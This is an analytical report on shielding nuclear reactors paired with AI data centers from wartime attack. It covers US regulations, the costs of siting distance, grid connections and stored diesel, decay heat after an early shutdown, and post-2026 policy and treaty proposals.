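A reactor and a data center would be safer a few kilometers apart, with separate electrical connections so that a raid on one couldn't damage the connections of both. If war threatened, it would also help to stock extra diesel for backup generators and shut the reactor down early. The law requires few of these precautions, because nuclear regulators generally leave defense against an army to the state.

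### What plant owners must defend against

US plant owners don't have to protect a reactor from attack by an enemy country. The regulation 10 CFR 50.13, in NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, exempts applicants for a reactor license from providing design features or other measures against such an attack. The exemption also covers enemies other than governments, so it could apply to a militia's drone. The same document contains a matching exemption for new standard designs and early site permits, which developers may use for small reactors beside data centers.

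The exemption dates from 1967, when an opponent of the Turkey Point plant in Florida argued that its builder should prepare for an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld it the next year. It makes sense for air defenses, which a power company can't be expected to run. But it also covers cheap design choices that only the owner can make, such as where a data center's cables join the plant.

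A plant's own security must be able to stop attacks up to a set strength, called the "design basis threat." In the United States, this includes a well-trained armed ground group, possibly helped by an insider, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in 2007 not to add air attacks, and a court upheld that decision in 2009.

RUSI found that Ukraine's National Guard units had trained and equipped themselves mainly to protect nuclear plants from terrorism, theft and sabotage. An officer at Chernobyl recalled "facing down a Blitzkrieg with pistols." RUSI recommended that governments plan for an invading army at their nuclear plants and that the IAEA include this threat in its standards.

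### Changes to the US rules

The main change the NRC has proposed since the 2026 attacks would loosen security. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, follows a May 2025 presidential order to reduce burdens on the industry and is not a response to the attacks. It would keep the design basis threat, which the NRC describes as focused on non-state actors, but drop the minimum of ten armed responders per site, cut tactical drills from four to two a year, and let some owners rely on the police if the NRC agreed. The NRC expects savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

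*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), quotes UCS's Edwin Lyman as saying the aim of the changes was "simply to save reactor owners money." The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security" (NRC, 2026). Having fewer guards would not affect a plant's protection against missiles, but it could matter if an enemy used saboteurs. With half as many drills, the NRC would also have less evidence that the remaining guards could do their job.

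One part of the proposal could help new sites by requiring designers to consider safety and security together from the start, when it costs least to move a data center or its substation away from a reactor. In a separate rule, the NRC set conditional end dates for its requirement that designers of new reactors assess the effects of a large aircraft crash.

Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counted 67 reports of drones over or near US nuclear sites between February 2024 and March 2026. In one case, five drones came within about 30 meters of a reactor in Louisiana. Nobody has explained these flights, and hobbyists may well have flown some of the drones.

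### What protection costs

The costs below are rough estimates from typical US construction prices. A 1,000 MW AI campus costs tens of billions of dollars, so even the most expensive item would add less than 1 percent to that.

| Measure | Rough cost | Main risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Data center 5 km from the reactor | $10–25 million for a longer line | Stray weapons hitting the plant |
| Separate grid connection for the data center | $50–150 million, and perhaps years of waiting | Damage to equipment that both sites use |
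| Another off-site power line, 50 km long | $100–250 million | Loss of off-site power |
| A month of diesel for one reactor | $1–2 million, plus tanks | Generators running dry in a long outage |
| Nets and metal screens | Low for a few transformers, high for a whole site | Small drones hitting outdoor equipment |

Putting distance between the plant and the data center probably gives the most protection for the money. Suppose that stray drones and debris from a raid land evenly within 2 km of the data center, an area of about 12.6 square kilometers. If a plant next to the data center has buildings and equipment covering a quarter of a square kilometer, about 2 percent of the strays would hit it. With ten strays, the chance of at least one hit would be about 18 percent, though most hits would release no radioactive material. Under the same assumption, none would hit a plant 5 km away.

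A separate grid connection could put developers back in the queue they hoped to avoid by building beside a reactor, and the delay may bother them more than the cost.

More power lines help a plant only if they don't fail together. Zaporizhzhia had ten working lines before the war and one by June 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia ‘extremely fragile’ relying on single off-site power line, IAEA warns* (2025). If each line is out of service 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, a plant with two lines has no outside power 1 percent of the time, and a plant with three has none 0.1 percent of the time. But if attacks on the wider grid also cut every line at once 2 percent of the time, the third line reduces the time without outside power only from about 3 percent to 2.1 percent.

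Rafael Grossi raised this problem in June 2026, after the attack on Barakah. He expected "a further look into the layout of external power supply lines," according to World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight*. He said some connections were "not designed for situations where loss of outside power could happen more frequently." He saw no need for a big overhaul of safety standards, but noted a greater emphasis on preparing for emergencies. His view is reasonable for existing plants, where new routes are slow and expensive to build, but the owner of a plant that is about to gain a data center will be redesigning the connections anyway.

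Storing more diesel is the cheapest protection against a long outage. Emergency generators are meant to run for a few days, according to *Nuclear Power and War*, a factsheet from the Austrian ministry BMK. If one reactor's safety systems need 5 MW, its generators burn about 30,000 liters a day, or 900,000 liters a month. That month's supply would run a 960 MW data center campus for less than four hours.

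A data center campus with a full day of backup fuel would hold about 5.8 million liters, enough to power the reactor's safety systems for more than six months. A contract could give the plant first claim on that fuel. The fuel would have to meet the plant's quality standards, and crews would need a safe way to move it, but meeting both requirements would be easier than bringing tankers through a war zone. The plant would also need spare parts for its generators.

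Barriers are less reliable. Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens, but the oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that many of these defenses couldn't guarantee protection from explosions or debris (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). Putting the servers underground would protect them better, but it could make the power supply the easier target. If the site is beside a reactor, that would move the danger toward equipment the plant needs, so an owner who hardens the data center should also separate its power connection from that equipment.

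### Shutting the reactor down early

Shutting down before an attack can reduce a plant's risk without any new construction. The table uses the decay heat formula for a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat and has run for a year. The last column assumes that all cooling stops when the reactor holds 300 tonnes of water at 30°C, of which 130 tonnes must boil away to expose the fuel.

| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Iodine-131 remaining | Time until the fuel is exposed |
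|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13 MW | 92% | 8 hours |
| 1 week | 7 MW | 55% | 15 hours |
| 1 month | 4 MW | 7% | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 2 MW | less than 0.1% | 2 days |
| 6 months | 1.3 MW | almost none | 3 days |

A week's warning gives crews nearly twice as much time as a day's warning, and a month's warning gives them more than three times as much. After a month, the benefit grows slowly. An early shutdown helps much less against a direct hit, because the cesium-137 remains.

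Barakah shows how hard it is to decide whether to shut reactors down when a war starts. The war with Iran began 78 days before the drone strike. If the Emirates had shut down all four reactors on the first day, each would have been producing about 3 MW of decay heat at the time of the strike, compared with about 18 MW one day after a shutdown from full power. But the country would have lost about 10 million megawatt-hours, a quarter of its electricity for 11 weeks, to avoid an outage that lasted a day and harmed nobody.

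Shutting down several reactors also weakens the grid that supplies their off-site power. A reactor can't restart on diesel generators, according to the Austrian factsheet, so a plant that shuts down as a precaution may be unable to restart if the grid fails. Lowering output during air raids, as Ukraine's operators have done, is a less disruptive compromise, but the fuel stays hot.

The data center's losses depend on its grid connection. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a 960 MW campus with full grid service would pay about $56 million for a month's supply from other stations, partly offset by what it would no longer pay the plant. A campus with little or no grid service would have to stop operating. If its chips cost $25 billion and stay useful for five years, each idle month would waste about $400 million of their value.

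The data center company would have a strong reason to argue against an early shutdown, and the plant's owner would lose income too. Their contract should settle beforehand who bears the loss, so that the plant's operators can decide on safety alone. A regulator could also set the conditions for a shutdown in advance.

### What governments did after the attacks

Russia has announced the most measures for data centers. Antoniuk reported that in late August 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it adequately. The decree covers energy, telecommunications, transport and utilities, and Russian media said it also affected data centers that serve government agencies and banks. Putin signed it before Ukraine's October strikes on Yandex and Sberbank, so it was not a response to them.

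After the Yandex strikes, the digital development ministry said it was in talks with the military about guarding data centers, KSL reported. The minister, Maksut Shadaev, also credited Yandex's backup systems and dispersed infrastructure with keeping its services running, according to Vesti. Dispersal is probably the better protection for ordinary services, but it helps less with training AI models, which needs many scarce chips in one place.

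By October 26, Russia's Digital Development Ministry had approved recommendations that sort critical data centers into three classes. The top class covers those whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. New sites in this class should be built underground or in bunkers, and existing ones should be made harder to see from the air and given layered defenses, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). The measures could raise customers' prices by up to 10 percent. The recommendations apply regardless of who owns the site and include electronic warfare equipment, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026).

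Neither account of the recommendations includes a minimum distance from nuclear plants. Military defenses for a data center beside a reactor could even increase the danger, because the exception in Article 56 of Additional Protocol I covers defenses of the plant but not of its customers.

### Agreements to protect plants

Grossi called for a protection zone around Zaporizhzhia in September 2022, but Russia and Ukraine never formally agreed to one, according to Power Magazine's *War and Nuclear Energy*. His five later principles were less demanding because they didn't require Russian forces to leave. RUSI proposed a general rule that would create a 1 km demilitarized zone around every plant, give its safety systems protected status, and set up direct communication between armies and nuclear regulators.

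A 1 km demilitarized zone would keep launchers out of turbine halls, but it would do little against long-range drones or damage to distant substations. It would also require an army that had just captured a plant to give up a position its enemy hesitates to shell. Governments are therefore more likely to accept such a zone in peacetime, before either side knows which of them will hold the plant.

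Protecting the grid would address a more common danger. UN News (2026) reported that fighting early in 2026 disrupted Ukraine's grid and caused one reactor to shut down automatically. It also reported that an IAEA team was already assessing ten substations that matter most for nuclear safety, and that Grossi said damage to them "must be avoided." Governments could exchange lists of such substations each year, as India and Pakistan do with their nuclear sites, and promise not to attack them.

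But the same substations also supply cities, factories and armies, so Russia would have to give up part of its campaign against Ukraine's grid. Russia could also suspect Ukraine of listing substations for their military value, and a dishonest enemy could use the list to choose targets. In March 2025 the two countries agreed to a 30-day pause in attacks on energy sites, and each soon accused the other of breaking it.

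A standing agreement on repairs would require much less. Each of the nine local ceasefires around Zaporizhzhia had to be negotiated separately. If the ceasefire for the August 2026 outage had begun automatically after three days and repairs had taken three more, the plant would have spent six days on generators instead of 18. The risk of losing all the generators would have fallen from 8.6 percent to 3 percent, assuming the same 0.5 percent daily chance as before.

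### Would an agreement cover compute?

Neither Grossi's principles nor RUSI's recommendations cover data centers. The closest precedents for protecting computers are narrow. The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem to mark the systems of hospitals and relief organizations, mainly to protect them from cyberattacks. Estonia keeps copies of government data on servers in Luxembourg, which have protection similar to an embassy's under an agreement that binds only those two countries.

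An enemy would have good reason to refuse a protected zone that included a data center, because the center's owner could secretly move military computing there. The zone's rules could ban military work and let inspectors check the operator's records, though cloud companies and armed forces would resist that.

Countries that fear a rival's AI would have a further reason to refuse an agreement that protected data centers, because they may want to keep the option of sabotaging it. Ukraine has its own reason to refuse, because Russia can't easily replace the chips in its data centers. Russia and Ukraine might still accept an agreement that protected only the plants and their power lines. A data center beside a reactor would then have no more protection than any other data center, and its owner would have to rely on distance and separate connections to keep an attack on it from reaching the plant.
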